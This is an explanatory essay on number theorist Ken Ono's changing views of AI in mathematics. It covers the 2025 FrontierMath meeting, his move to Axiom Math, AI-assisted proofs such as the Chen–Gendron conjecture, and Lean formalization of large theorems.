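# Ken Ono on what AI means for mathematicians and mathematics

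## How Ono's view of AI changed between 2024 and 2026

Ken Ono is an American number theorist who studies primes, partitions (the ways of writing a whole number as a sum of smaller ones) and formulas that go back to the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. He dropped out of high school, got into the University of Chicago without a diploma and graduated with a 2.7 average. He told Wardah Kamran, for a University of Virginia profile, that he went on to graduate school at UCLA mostly to buy time. He taught at Emory University and in 2019 moved to the University of Virginia, where he held an endowed chair and advised the provost on science and engineering. By his own count in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), he has advised 35 PhD students. In December 2025 he went on leave to become the founding mathematician of Axiom Math, a Palo Alto company that builds AI to find and check proofs. A former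 student, Carina Hong, runs the company, and Ono holds shares in it.

AI here mostly means large language models, which are systems trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer text. ChatGPT runs on one. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, which Ono encountered in Berkeley in 2025, is a large language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. These models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce confident statements with no basis. This is a serious problem in mathematics because one false step can ruin a proof. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe but have not proved. A lemma is a smaller proved result used as a step towards a larger one. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, and formalization means translating an ordinary written proof into such a language.

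Ono's own statements, read in chronological order, only partly fit the usual press account of him as a sceptic whom AI converted.

### Before 2025

The main relic of the sceptical period is a joke. Ono used to begin many of his talks with the words "My name is Ken Ono, and I am NI", short for "naturally intelligent". The line comes from The Wall Street Journal's *The Math Legend Who Just Left Academia*, the December 2025 profile that made his move widely known, and SwimSwam's *Renowned Professor Ken Ono Taking Leave From Virginia* quoted it from there. (SwimSwam is a swimming news site. Ono also analyses the strokes of Olympic swimmers.)

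Apart from the joke, this stage is known mainly from Ono's later recollections. The Storytel episode notes for his earlier interview with the economist Steve Levitt, on the podcast *People I (Mostly) Admire*, give no sign that the two discussed AI. The notes cover mathematics as art, a Hollywood film and fast swimmers, and none of the six background works they list is about AI.

Ono's recollections agree fairly well. He told Kamran that his "knee-jerk reaction" to ChatGPT had been that his computer would never prove the theorems he proves. In April 2026 he told Physics Today that before the Berkeley meeting he had been "very skeptical that AI could be useful for research in mathematics", and he recalled early versions of ChatGPT that treated 9.11 as larger than 9.8. He presumably thought his creativity kept him safe. In May 2025 he still named "the creative bits" and the leaps of faith as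 the things AI struggles with, in Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, an interview filmed at the Berkeley meeting.

Ono was paying attention to AI despite his doubts. In the same interview he said that he and others at Virginia had spent about two and a half years in "very high level discussions" on preparing the university for AI, and that he sat on an advisory board of the US National Security Agency that worried about misinformation and the loss of control over basic infrastructure. YesPress' *The Professor Who Lost His Race With the Machine* later described him before the shock as "a carefree university professor". That description is hard to reconcile with his having been, by his own account, in meetings about AI since roughly the end of 2022.

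### Two days in Berkeley

The meeting grew out of FrontierMath, a benchmark, or fixed set of problems for comparing AI systems. The nonprofit Epoch AI had built it with money from OpenAI. The problems are original and mostly unpublished, so that a model cannot simply recall the answers. The first three tiers held 300 problems. *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, the Scientific American report that made the meeting famous, says that earlier models had solved fewer than 2% and that by April 2025 o4-mini solved around 20%. Epoch AI wanted a fourth tier of about 50 research-level problems but was collecting them too slowly, so it invited mathematicians to spend a weekend finishing the set.

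Thirty mathematicians met on 17 and 18 May 2025 and worked in groups of six. Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* lists Ono as one of five judges, responsible for number theory. Each problem that o4-mini could not solve earned its author $7,500, and everyone also got travel, lodging and a $1,500 stipend. Participants signed a non-disclosure agreement and discussed problems only over the messaging app Signal, since e-mails might end up in a model's training data. Scientific American called the meeting clandestine. Aravind Asok, a mathematician who took part, disagreed in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (2025). He wrote that the meeting was invitation-only but not secret in any dramatic sense, because Epoch AI had advertised it on social media and the agreement covered only the problems.

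Asok set out the rules for each problem. It had to have a definite answer that a computer could check, such as a large integer. The answer had to be nearly impossible to guess, so that anyone who got it right had probably reasoned their way to it. If the solution needed heavy computation, the author had to supply scripts that reached the answer in under an hour on ordinary hardware.

By Saturday night the model was solving too many of the candidate problems, and Ono was frustrated. He tried one of his own, a good PhD-level problem that he told Scientific American "experts in my field would recognize as an open question", and watched o4-mini work on it for ten minutes. The model spent about two minutes on the literature and a few more practising on an easier "toy" case, then turned to the full problem. Five minutes later it gave a correct answer, with a note that no citation was necessary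 because "the mystery number was computed by me!" Early on Sunday Ono wrote to the others on Signal. "I was not prepared to be contending with an LLM like this," he said. Of its reasoning, he said, "That's what a scientist does. That's frightening."

The group did in the end find ten problems that o4-mini could not solve.

### An open question with a known answer

Something is wrong with this story as it stands. The mathematicians were supposed to write problems they could solve themselves, but an open question is one that nobody has solved. If Ono's problem was really open, it is unclear how anyone knew within ten minutes, or by the next morning, that the answer was correct.

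There are several possible explanations. The general question may have been open even though Ono could compute the particular number he asked for; the remark about a "mystery number" suggests that the answer was a single number. Or he may have solved the problem and not published it, which is plausible because Epoch AI asked participants to prepare a problem around a technique from their own research. Or Ono, who was there as a judge, may have been trying something out and not felt bound by the entry rules. Neither Epoch AI's pages on the symposium nor Asok's account shows which explanation is right. Asok wrote his post partly to correct press reports, with help from Ravi Vakil, the judge for algebraic geometry, but he never mentions Ono's problem in it.

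It does give reasons to be careful with stories like this. When participants read a model's working after a correct answer, they sometimes found that it had solved a much simpler related problem with the same answer. Asok compares this to an exam script that gets "the right answer for the wrong reason" and would fail. Stories of solved problems also spread from group to group and were repeated. The models were very good at finding references and using standard methods, but they showed no aptitude for geometric reasoning, and in combinatorics they got stuck when a problem needed several steps and some ingenuity. None of these examples comes from number theory, so o4-mini may have been stronger in Ono's field than in the others.

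Eleven months later Ono himself told the story more modestly. He told Physics Today that one could ask the model a research-level problem and it "might not get the right answer, but it said the right things" and knew the right papers. Both accounts can be true, because the first concerns a single problem and the second the model's general behaviour, but the emphasis has moved from solving an open question to knowing the literature. The later account probably describes o4-mini's abilities better, since it matches what Asok saw. The Signal message is still better evidence of how Ono felt that weekend than anything he said in 2026.

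### The sceptic who already had a copilot

The interview filmed at the meeting is harder to reconcile with the conversion story. Ono mentions that he has been at work for "just 5 or 6 hours", which seems to place the interview on the Saturday, before the evening when o4-mini solved his problem, yet he is already enthusiastic. He says that Epoch AI had asked the participants to treat the model as an opponent, but their eyes lit up when they tried it, and the bigger lesson they would take home was that AI "is really meant to be a copilot". He says he uses AI in his own research to fill gaps in his reading and, increasingly, as "a discovery tool". He mentions a paper on prime numbers, published the year before, whose first hints had come from a computer. On a scale where 0 is a pocket calculator and 10 makes researchers obsolete, he rates AI's coming effect on mathematical research at seven,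 "maybe eight".

Ono even spoke favourably of hallucination, telling Epoch AI that mathematicians at their best hallucinate too. He meant that they leap beyond what the literature supports and are occasionally right. But mathematicians have learned to recognise a false leap, he said, and AI "isn't always great at" that.

Ono says he arrived "very skeptical" that AI could be useful in research, yet on what appears to be the first afternoon he was describing how he used it in research. His later account probably compresses a gradual change into one weekend, as people's accounts of their own conversions tend to do. If so, he was frightened on Saturday night by how the model reasoned, rather than by its usefulness. He had taken the models for well-read assistants, but he saw one set itself an easier case, learn from it and go back to the hard one, which he had thought only scientists did. "I've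 never seen that kind of reasoning before in models," he told Scientific American.

Kamran's profile suggests the same. It is undated, but its details place it around the middle of 2025, either before or after the Berkeley meeting. In it, Ono says that two years earlier he thought AI was just accumulated human knowledge, with nothing in it that looked like human thought. He has since changed his mind: "No. We are there now." If Kamran spoke to him before May, he was hardly a sceptic by the time o4-mini is supposed to have converted him.

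Ono's opinion of the models later cooled. By April 2026 he was calling large language models "the most awesome librarians" and also "stochastic parrots", a critics' phrase for systems that string words together by probability without understanding them. Both descriptions rate the models below human-like thought. Ono may well believe this for good reasons, and a year of close work with the models would give him some. But he gave this cooler assessment after joining Axiom, and it is convenient for the company, whose business is to supply the checking that the models cannot do for themselves.

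### From grief to Palo Alto

"I was depressed last June and July," Ono told Physics Today, describing the weeks after Berkeley. The model had been trained on all the papers he had written over thirty years, and his core work now seemed "accessible with just a few keystrokes". He reasoned that his next paper would largely follow from his earlier thinking, so a system that had absorbed his old work was uncomfortably close to producing that paper. He took some comfort in the last 3–5% of the effort on a theorem, where a mathematician has to find an elegant new argument or push through a calculation that no model can look up. Then he wondered whether his career had come down to looking for problems where he could contribute only that last part.

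He gave this account in an interview nine or ten months later, when he already had the new job, and he may have exaggerated the low point to make a better story of his recovery. But he also expressed the fear at the time, in the Signal message and in his remarks to Scientific American, where he called it "a grave mistake" to tell colleagues that general AI would never come.

He says he recovered when he realised that much of what AI could take over was routine anyway, and that he could check its work where it hallucinated. He no longer thought mathematics was ending, and he had "a new mission". He asked himself whether he would serve science better by writing twenty more papers for a few specialists or by joining what he called "this movement". He had several offers in Silicon Valley and took the one from Hong, then 24, who had started Axiom in March 2025, two months before the Berkeley meeting.

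The Wall Street Journal's headline described Ono as leaving academia, but he wrote on Facebook, "This isn't a goodbye to UVA, just a new chapter," as quoted in VnExpress' *Legendary US mathematician Ken Ono*. SwimSwam reported that he would continue to supervise his Virginia students remotely. At Axiom he writes internal papers for the engineers on how mathematicians work and speaks for the company, but he does not write code. In May 2026, Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) cited his claim that Axiom's system had in some cases produced a complete proof of an open research problem, checked by computer in Lean, in roughly 24 hours. He was now promoting an ability that had frightened him a year earlier, when an AI answered one such question in ten minutes.

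### What happened to Tier 4

At the meeting, Epoch AI asked Ono how long the new problems would remain unsolved by AI. He hoped the score would be zero "for quite some time", but doubted "very much" that it would still be zero by 2030.

The forecast was right but far too cautious. The hope failed at once, because o4-mini already stood at 6.25% on the day Epoch AI announced Tier 4 (the forecasting site Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*). Grok 4 scored 2% in July 2025 (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*), GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 private problems, or 13% (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and Gemini 3 Pro then reached 19% (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). Scores then climbed steeply, to 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026 (Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*) and 38% for GPT-5.4 (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).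 In June, Epoch AI measured Claude Fable 5 at 88% (The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*). GPT-6 Astra, which was out by September, scored 98% (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*), about sixteen months after Ono's forecast.

OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has had access to 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, which raises the suspicion that its models had an unfair advantage. The split scores for GPT-5.2 Pro show no sign of one. Epoch AI found that the model solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of the 20 that OpenAI could not. A good part of the original Tier 4 was also faulty. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. That leaves 43, so the 88% and 98% are not strictly comparable with the 38%. Some of the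 early failures may also have been due to errors in the benchmark. In one case from January 2026, the grading program had been marking correct answers wrong.

On the Sunday in Berkeley, the participants had talked about an inevitable "tier five" of questions that even the best mathematicians could not answer. Epoch AI has since built something close to it. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists a first benchmark of unsolved problems in January 2026 and another in September, made up of 68 problems from the collection of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all of which were still unsolved in August.

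Ono's interviewer asked whether a human, an AI or the two together would solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that governs how the primes are distributed. Ono had co-written a paper on the hypothesis that got wide press coverage, according to Kettlewell (2019) in *Not Just About the Numbers*. He did not choose an answer, but said that he would like to see a proof in his lifetime, and that maybe AI would reveal a pattern which, if it did not prove the hypothesis, would at least establish enough to secure its consequences. Eighteen months later, on 20 November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson woke up to the news that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized form of the hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof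 came with 17.4 million lines of Lean.

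## What Ono would leave to AI and what he would keep for mathematicians

Ono calls AI a "copilot" in research, and he was already using the word on the first day in Berkeley. The jobs he would give AI change as a project moves from reading to proving and then to choosing the next problem.

In April 2026 Ono told Physics Today that people should distinguish at least three kinds of AI. He compared large language models to librarians who have access to nearly everything people have written but are prone to mistakes. He called verification software, which checks proofs in Lean, "the math teacher". The third kind is machine learning that looks for patterns people cannot spot. Ono thinks this kind has had the greatest successes in science, citing AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

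The scheme is sensible, but it also suits Axiom, in which Ono holds shares. Axiom makes verification tools and in March 2026 released a pattern-finding tool called Axplorer, while the librarians, which Ono ranks lowest, come mostly from other companies. Axios reported that Axiom raised money that spring at a valuation of $1.6 billion.

### Finding the literature

Ono is happy to leave much of the searching to a language model. He told Physics Today that it keeps him from missing references and leads him to fields he would never have looked at. One sleepless night, he asked a model who at Stanford combined mathematics with neuroscience. An hour later he was reading about brain cells that form a virtual hexagonal lattice and help people navigate. As a number theorist, he had thought about lattices for years without knowing that they had a role in the brain. He has since worked his way up from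 magazine articles to textbooks.

Few mathematicians would disagree with this. When Understanding AI interviewed mathematicians at their international congress in July 2026 for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, the use of AI they described most often was finding techniques in unfamiliar areas. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, said he used to face a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it applied to his problem. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon said his colleagues feel less threatened by a powerful search engine than by a system that proves theorems.

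Ono told Hoo You Know, a newsletter for University of Virginia students, that niche problems used to look like the hardest ones but now seem simpler for AI than heavily studied topics. A niche question may have only five or six papers behind it, so a model can find them quickly and give an answer. On a popular topic, he said, there is so much text that models are "stuck in a maze" and cannot tell where the truth is. He thinks this helps explain why they hallucinate about things that seem obvious. The theory is counterintuitive, since a model has seen much less text about a niche topic. It is plausible for questions whose answers are already in print, but it may not hold for unsolved problems.

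### Spotting patterns: an equation for the primes

The paper on primes that Ono brought up in Berkeley was *Integer partitions detect the primes* (2024), by Craig, van Ittersum and Ono. It contains equations that hold for prime numbers and fail for every other whole number above 1. The simplest uses two functions that the mathematician Percy MacMahon studied about a century ago.

To find M₁(n), take every partition of n that uses only one size of part, note how many times that part occurs, and add up these counts. To find M₂(n), take every partition that uses exactly two different sizes, multiply the two counts together, and add up the products. The first theorem in the paper is that, for n of at least 2,

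(n² − 3n + 2)M₁(n) − 8M₂(n) = 0

exactly when n is prime. For composite n the left-hand side is positive.

For n = 4, the partitions with one part size are 4, 2+2 and 1+1+1+1, with counts 1, 2 and 4, so M₁(4) = 7. The partitions with two part sizes are 3+1, which contributes 1 × 1, and 2+1+1, which contributes 1 × 2, so M₂(4) = 3. The bracket equals 16 − 12 + 2 = 6. The result is 6 × 7 − 8 × 3 = 18, and 4 is not prime.

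For n = 5, the one-size partitions are 5 and 1+1+1+1+1, so M₁(5) = 1 + 5 = 6. There are five partitions with two sizes: 4+1, 3+2, 3+1+1, 2+2+1 and 2+1+1+1. They contribute 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so M₂(5) = 9. The bracket is now 12, and 12 × 6 − 8 × 9 = 0. Van Ittersum (2025) tabulates the values up to n = 15 in slides with the same title as the paper, and the zeros are at 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

The paper's argument is short, and is slightly compressed here. M₁(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and M₂(n) can be written in terms of the divisors and their cubes. Substituting these turns the left-hand side into the sum of d(n² − n + 1 − d²) over all divisors d of n. The divisors 1 and n contribute n² − n and n − n², which cancel. A prime has no other divisors, so the sum is zero. A composite number has at least one more, and any such divisor is at most n/2, so its term is positive and the sum is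 too. For n = 4, the only other divisor is 2, and 2 × (13 − 4) = 18, as before.

Ono told Kamran that none of the equations rely on trial division, which means testing a number by dividing it by smaller ones. This is true of the equations as written, since one can list partitions without dividing anything, but the proof uses divisors. Ono values the result as theory and does not present it as a practical test for large primes.

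Ono told Epoch AI that the first hints of the formulas came because "computers said, I think there's this pattern", and Epoch AI printed this part of the interview under a heading about how AI helped to reveal them. In the paper, however, Craig and colleagues mention no AI, only a computer search for further equations, some numerical evidence and a routine calculation in linear algebra. They trace the project to a conference in Cologne and a question from Robert Schneider, a former student of Ono's according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians Come Up with ‘Mind-Blowing’ Method for Defining Prime Numbers*. They also credit a key lemma to an unpublished note by Lelièvre, which van Ittersum dates to 2004.

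The hints almost certainly came from ordinary computation. The paper dates from May 2024, a year before the meeting where Ono says he stopped doubting that AI could help with research. He would have had little reason for that doubt if a language model had already helped him find a theorem about primes. The example does show why he wants machines to look for patterns. A computer can work through far more cases than a person can, and a mathematician can then prove the patterns it finds, as number theorists were doing long before ChatGPT.

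### Lemmas and the last few per cent

Ono told Physics Today that crafting the solution takes 90% of a mathematician's mental effort but may fill only a third of a paper. The other two-thirds repeats or frames what the field already knows. He would let AI write much of that, and lemmas too, with a mathematician checking its work.

On these figures, an AI that wrote all of the other two-thirds would save only a tenth of the thinking. Any larger saving has to come from the lemmas, which are part of the solution, so Ono is already giving AI some of the 90%. Only the last 3–5%, the elegant new argument or the hard calculation, remains beyond what AI can do. The estimates imply that most of the work of solving a problem is closer to looking things up than mathematicians like to believe, which is roughly the thought that had depressed him in the summer of 2025. Ono was speaking off the cuff, and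 nobody has measured any of these percentages.

By the time he gave that interview, his own company had a case in which AI had supplied the elegant new argument.

### The Chen–Gendron conjecture

Around 2021, Dawei Chen and Quentin Gendron were studying differentials, objects from calculus that measure distance along curved surfaces. A long series of geometric arguments reduced their problem to a statement about whole numbers that they could not prove. They published it as a conjecture in an appendix.

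The conjecture concerns an odd number k of at least 3 and a whole number n such that neither n nor n + 1 shares a factor with k. It is about the number of pairs of whole numbers b₁ and b₂, each between 1 and (k − 1)/2, that add up to at least (k + 1)/2 and for which b₂ and n × b₁ leave the same remainder on division by k. The conjecture is that this number is odd exactly when (k + 1)/4, rounded down, is odd. With k = 5 and n = 1, only (2, 2) qualifies, so the count is 1, and 6/4 rounds down to 1, so both are odd. With k = 7 and n = 1, (2, 2) and (3, 3) qualify, so the count is 2, and 8/4 is 2, so both are even.

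Chen spent hours trying and failing to get a proof from ChatGPT. In January 2026 he ran into Ono at a mathematics conference reception in Washington and told him about the problem. WIRED's *A New AI Math Startup Just Cracked 4 Previously Unsolved Problems* reports that Ono came back the next morning with a proof from AxiomProver, Axiom's system. "What AxiomProver found was something that all the humans had missed," Ono told the magazine. He called it "a new paradigm for proving theorems".

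*Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the division of labour unusually clearly in a separate appendix. Four of the five authors, including Ono but not Dawei Chen, work at Axiom. They gave AxiomProver only the statement of the conjecture, without references, geometry or any hint of a method. The system restated the problem using Jacobi symbols, which number theorists have used since the nineteenth century and which equal 1 or −1 here, and reduced it to an identity between two sums. In a separate run, without human help, it wrote a Lean proof of that identity and correctly marked one of the assumptions as unnecessary. The humans decided which part to formalize and wrote the paper without AI.

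The mathematicians found the question and did the geometry, and AxiomProver did the step that had stopped them. Ono's remark about what humans had missed is accurate but flattering to AxiomProver. The proof takes a few pages and rests on standard facts, and few number theorists may have worked on a conjecture in the appendix of a geometry paper. Still, AxiomProver took one night to do a step that had stopped Chen, an expert, for years.

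The case does not support Ono's theory about niche problems. The problem was very niche, with only a handful of papers on the subject, and ChatGPT made no progress on it. The solution came from a connection to classical number theory, well outside those papers.

By September 2026, the hard step seemed even less likely to need a human. OpenAI announced that month that its models had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and Scott Aaronson wrote that he did not expect to prove another theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it", as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026).

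### Good questions

Ono's strongest claim is about choosing what to work on. In the Berkeley interview, he told Epoch AI that mathematicians will never be obsolete "because an AI doesn't know how to generate good questions". This is why he rated AI's effect on mathematical research only seven or eight out of ten. In the same interview, he gave AI's effect on the world as a whole a ten, on a scale where ten meant the industrial revolution.

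A good question in Ono's sense drives a theory, unlike the follow-up questions that ChatGPT offers at the end of an answer. Such a question usually starts from humility. The mathematician lists the problems she would love to solve but cannot, then looks for a "baby step question" that might shed some light on one of them. She may work through thirty of these over 20 or 30 years before she reaches the real goal.

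Ono defends hallucination as part of the same argument. He told Epoch AI that perhaps nine times out of ten a mathematician's wild guess is "just a dumb question", but even then she learns not to try that approach again. The models' transcripts reminded him of this. He would see a couple of pages of impressive work, a mistake, a return to an earlier step, and then a few lines of Chinese or French. He felt that he was talking to a graduate student.

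In proofs, engineers can fix much of the models' weakness at spotting false guesses by adding a checker, as Axiom does by combining language models with Lean. The system can then make even unlikely guesses and keep only those that pass. But Lean can't check whether a true statement is interesting, so it doesn't help the models identify which questions are worth asking.

Axiom's early work fits Ono's claim. Chen and Gendron posed their own conjecture. In another case, AxiomProver produced both the formal statement and the proof of a conjecture about numerical semigroups (sets of whole numbers closed under addition), but people had picked the problem. They chose it partly because they thought it could be proved with Lean's existing library, as they explain in *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026). Neither case shows that an AI could not have chosen a good problem, because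 nobody asked it to.

Ono's other remarks make "never" hard to defend. He immediately added that it would be "a profound moment" if AI did learn to ask good questions, so he did not rule it out. At about the same time, he told Kamran that people need to teach AI to recognise its mistakes and "pivot to a different kind of question", which implies that at least part of the skill can be taught. He told Epoch AI that many of his own flashes of insight now looked to him like what neural networks do, "but just biologically". Part of his job at Axiom is to help turn the habits of successful mathematicians into code.

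The claim also leaves a role for fewer people than it seems to. Ono called those who can ask such questions "very special people" and said "we don't have many" of them. Most working mathematicians spend much of their time on questions someone else has posed.

### What the Riemann hypothesis tests

In May 2025 Ono hoped that AI might at least prove the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis. He estimated that about a thousand papers in the previous 20 to 25 years had assumed the hypothesis. But he called it a sledgehammer, and thought that many of those papers' results might need only something weaker.

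Something like the lighter tool did come first. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, OpenAI released 377 results on 6 October 2026, almost all of them from a simple prompt, including two proofs of a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis followed six weeks later, so the papers that had assumed it no longer depended on an unproven statement. Ono had badly underestimated what AI would do. The proof also counts against his theory about saturated topics, since few problems have a larger literature.

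For a while the work seemed to fit Ono's copilot model. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, made repeated attempts to get closer to a proof with Claude, the company's model, and his expertise played a major part in them. Then, by his own account, Claude's work went beyond what he understood. He published before he had mastered much of the surrounding mathematics, and Claude's attempts at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

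The proof may count against Ono's claim even though Riemann posed the main question in 1859, because Ono describes most good questions as the small ones that come up along the way. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio wrote that the proof contains basically all the number theory of the last 50 years, so there must have been a great many small questions. Alpöge can hardly have posed all of those that arose in mathematics he had not yet mastered. If Claude posed some of them, AI has begun to do what was supposed to keep mathematicians in work. We don't yet know whether AI can start a new theory that other mathematicians want to pursue, and it might take decades to find out.

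### Staying ahead

Jacob Tsimerman thinks there is much less time than that. He received a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced at the winners' press conference that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. The next day he told Understanding AI that "very shortly AI will become robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". Several mathematicians had told the same reporter that AI would not be good at building theories, which is close to Ono's point about questions. Tsimerman was unimpressed and replied that people had said AI would never do mathematics, and then that it would do contest problems but never research.

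Earlier predictions failed, but the next one may not. Greg Burnham, who works on benchmarks at Epoch AI, thought the evidence was consistent with either a limit on AI's originality or no limit. But he said this before the results of September, October and November, which make Tsimerman's forecast look better than it did in July, at least for proving theorems.

Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal at the same congress, expects AI to help mathematicians rather than replace them. He said people will invent the theories and AI will fill in technical details, and as AI improves, mathematicians will "redefine what are technical details". People have long responded to automation this way, by moving to work that machines cannot yet do.

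Ono does not appear to have answered Tsimerman directly, but by the middle of 2026 he had turned against Deng's kind of answer. In a filmed interview that YesPress wrote up, he said that if the goal is "always to stay ahead of AI", "we're going to lose". He added that nobody wants to watch Usain Bolt run a mile against a motorcycle, yet people still watch the Olympics. The comparison is a good reason to go on doing mathematics, but it is less comforting as career advice because very few people make a living from running.

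Ono himself has not quite given up the race. In the same interview, he defined intelligence as conceiving new concepts and connecting them deeply, which again reserves something for people. But AxiomProver linked a counting problem to Jacobi symbols, which looks a lot like connecting concepts.

On 10 September 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ono told about 150 students, postdocs and professors at the University of California, Berkeley that the students might be entering a profession that "might not even exist" or would be very different from what they expected. This is consistent with his claim that mathematicians will never be obsolete only if the "very special people" outlast the profession around them. When Ono said that mathematicians would do their "very best" to prevent the future the students feared, one student asked what his very best was. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer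 (2026) wanted to know how Ono had answered and complained that Quanta had not reported it.

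## Checking proofs and judging mathematical work

In Berkeley, Ono worried about the quality of o4-mini's reasoning and also that people might trust the model too much. Ono and Yang-Hui He, a mathematician at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, both raised the second concern with Scientific American. Yang-Hui He said that besides proof by induction and proof by contradiction, there is "proof by intimidation", and that o4-mini had mastered it because "it says everything with so much confidence".

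An AI model's wrong proof can look like a good one, unlike a weak student's, which usually looks weak. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Lauren Williams of Harvard says that checking a convincing AI proof for mistakes takes a lot of time. In February 2026, AI systems tried ten research questions in a test called First Proof, and in May it was still unclear whether some of their answers were right. A mid-2026 essay in Boston Review quotes Andrew Blumberg, who helped to organise the test, as saying that mathematicians assume good faith from their human colleagues, who have reputations to protect, whereas machines "can produce an endless succession of wrong proofs". Asking a second model to check the first helps only somewhat, because models miss many errors and also report errors that don't exist (Castelvecchi, 2026).

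Ono told YesPress in 2026 that "knowledge is now cheap" but that knowing how to use and verify it "has become expensive", and Axiom wants to sell that verification.

### From an argument to a checked proof

The process starts with an informal proof, in the usual mixture of sentences and formulas. A person or an AI system then writes the theorem and its proof in Lean. Here is a very small example, which proves that adding a whole number to itself gives an even number:

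```
theorem double_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, by omega⟩
```

The first line is the statement that for every natural number n there is some k for which n + n equals 2 × k. The second line is the proof. It uses n as k, then calls `omega`, a built-in procedure for simple arithmetic, to show that n + n equals 2 × n. Lean expands this into elementary logical steps, and a part of the program called the kernel checks each one. If the second line had used n + 1 instead, Lean would have reported an error.

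A confident tone doesn't affect the kernel's check. When a check fails, the author has to repair the proof, but the theorem may still be true, since the proof may only have skipped a step. Showing that a theorem is false requires proving its negation.

People have to do the last step, which is to compare the formal statement with the theorem they had in mind and decide whether the theorem was worth proving.

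### What can still go wrong

Suppose the translator had left out the "2 ×" and written only that there is some k for which n + n equals k. Lean would accept a proof of that too, but the proof would show only that n + n equals some number. The mistake is easy to see in a two-line example, but in advanced mathematics it can go unnoticed inside a definition. On the Lean community's chat forum (2026), someone posted a formal definition of a reductive group, an important object in algebra, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London replied that "this definition is no good".

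Buzzard's project at Imperial accordingly has people define the hard objects and machines write the proofs for at least 100 recent theorems, according to Felix (2025), the college's student newspaper. One aim is a tool to help referees.

A reader also has to know what the proof assumes. In 2019 Floris van Doorn stated a famous theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, in Lean without proving it. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (2019), he explained that he did this by adding an axiom that lets the user omit any proof. This was a sensible way to record a statement, but under that axiom Lean would also accept that 1 equals 2. A reader can list the axioms behind a theorem with a single command. Reservoir's *odd-order* (2026), a page in Lean's package directory, shows the output for one large proof, which rests only on Lean's three standard axioms. The kernel itself could contain a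 bug, so people have written independent checkers, and a public benchmark of them opened in 2026, according to Lean's website.

Ono told Physics Today that he wants Axiom's tool to give people "absolute confidence" about whether a mathematical statement is correct. Lean comes very close to this for the statement as written in the file, but it can't give the same confidence that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. This limitation hardly matters for the Chen–Gendron conjecture, whose statement is a few lines about whole numbers. It matters much more when the definitions are hard to get right.

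### The enormous theorem

Axiom's largest demonstration so far is a proof of the theorem that van Doorn had stated but not proved. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification lists all of them, as 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups.

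About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. They announced it as complete in 1983, but it had a gap, which was filled in 2004 with another 1,200 pages. In early September, Han (2026) reported in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that a team led from Tsinghua University had used AI to formalize four theorems on the way to the classification, in about 994,000 lines of Lean. Yuan Zhou, a member of the team, said that a full formalization was still very far off.

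Axiom announced one less than eight weeks later. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. They covered about 625 pages of the original proof a day. Han notes that 15 people once spent six years formalizing just one of the theorems involved, which says that every finite group of odd order can be built from the simplest kind of building block. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 715 papers and books and name Ono among the mathematical contributors.

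The translation turned up many typing errors and forgotten assumptions, and 34 departures from the published record that Axiom considered noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification depends. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) traces the problem to a 1986 proof by Walter, which relied on a claim that fails for a group called PSL₂(49). Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) points out that the theorem is still true. To repair the argument, Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon and used a new result built on Solomon's 1976 work. Huxiu gives the AI most of the credit for this result, but its summary also mentions the two experts, and Axiom writes only that "the work" produced it.

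This is good evidence for Ono's case. Experts had accepted a faulty proof for forty years, and a machine-checked translation exposed it in under a month. Nobody will ever read the translation, which would take about four years at one line a second, eight hours every day. Anyone can rerun the check instead. Specialists do need to read the final statement and its definitions, including those of the 26 sporadic groups.

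The result affected Ono personally. Huxiu reports that he wept and wrote a tribute to his father, a mathematician who died in January 2026 and who had introduced him to great group theorists when Ono was a child.

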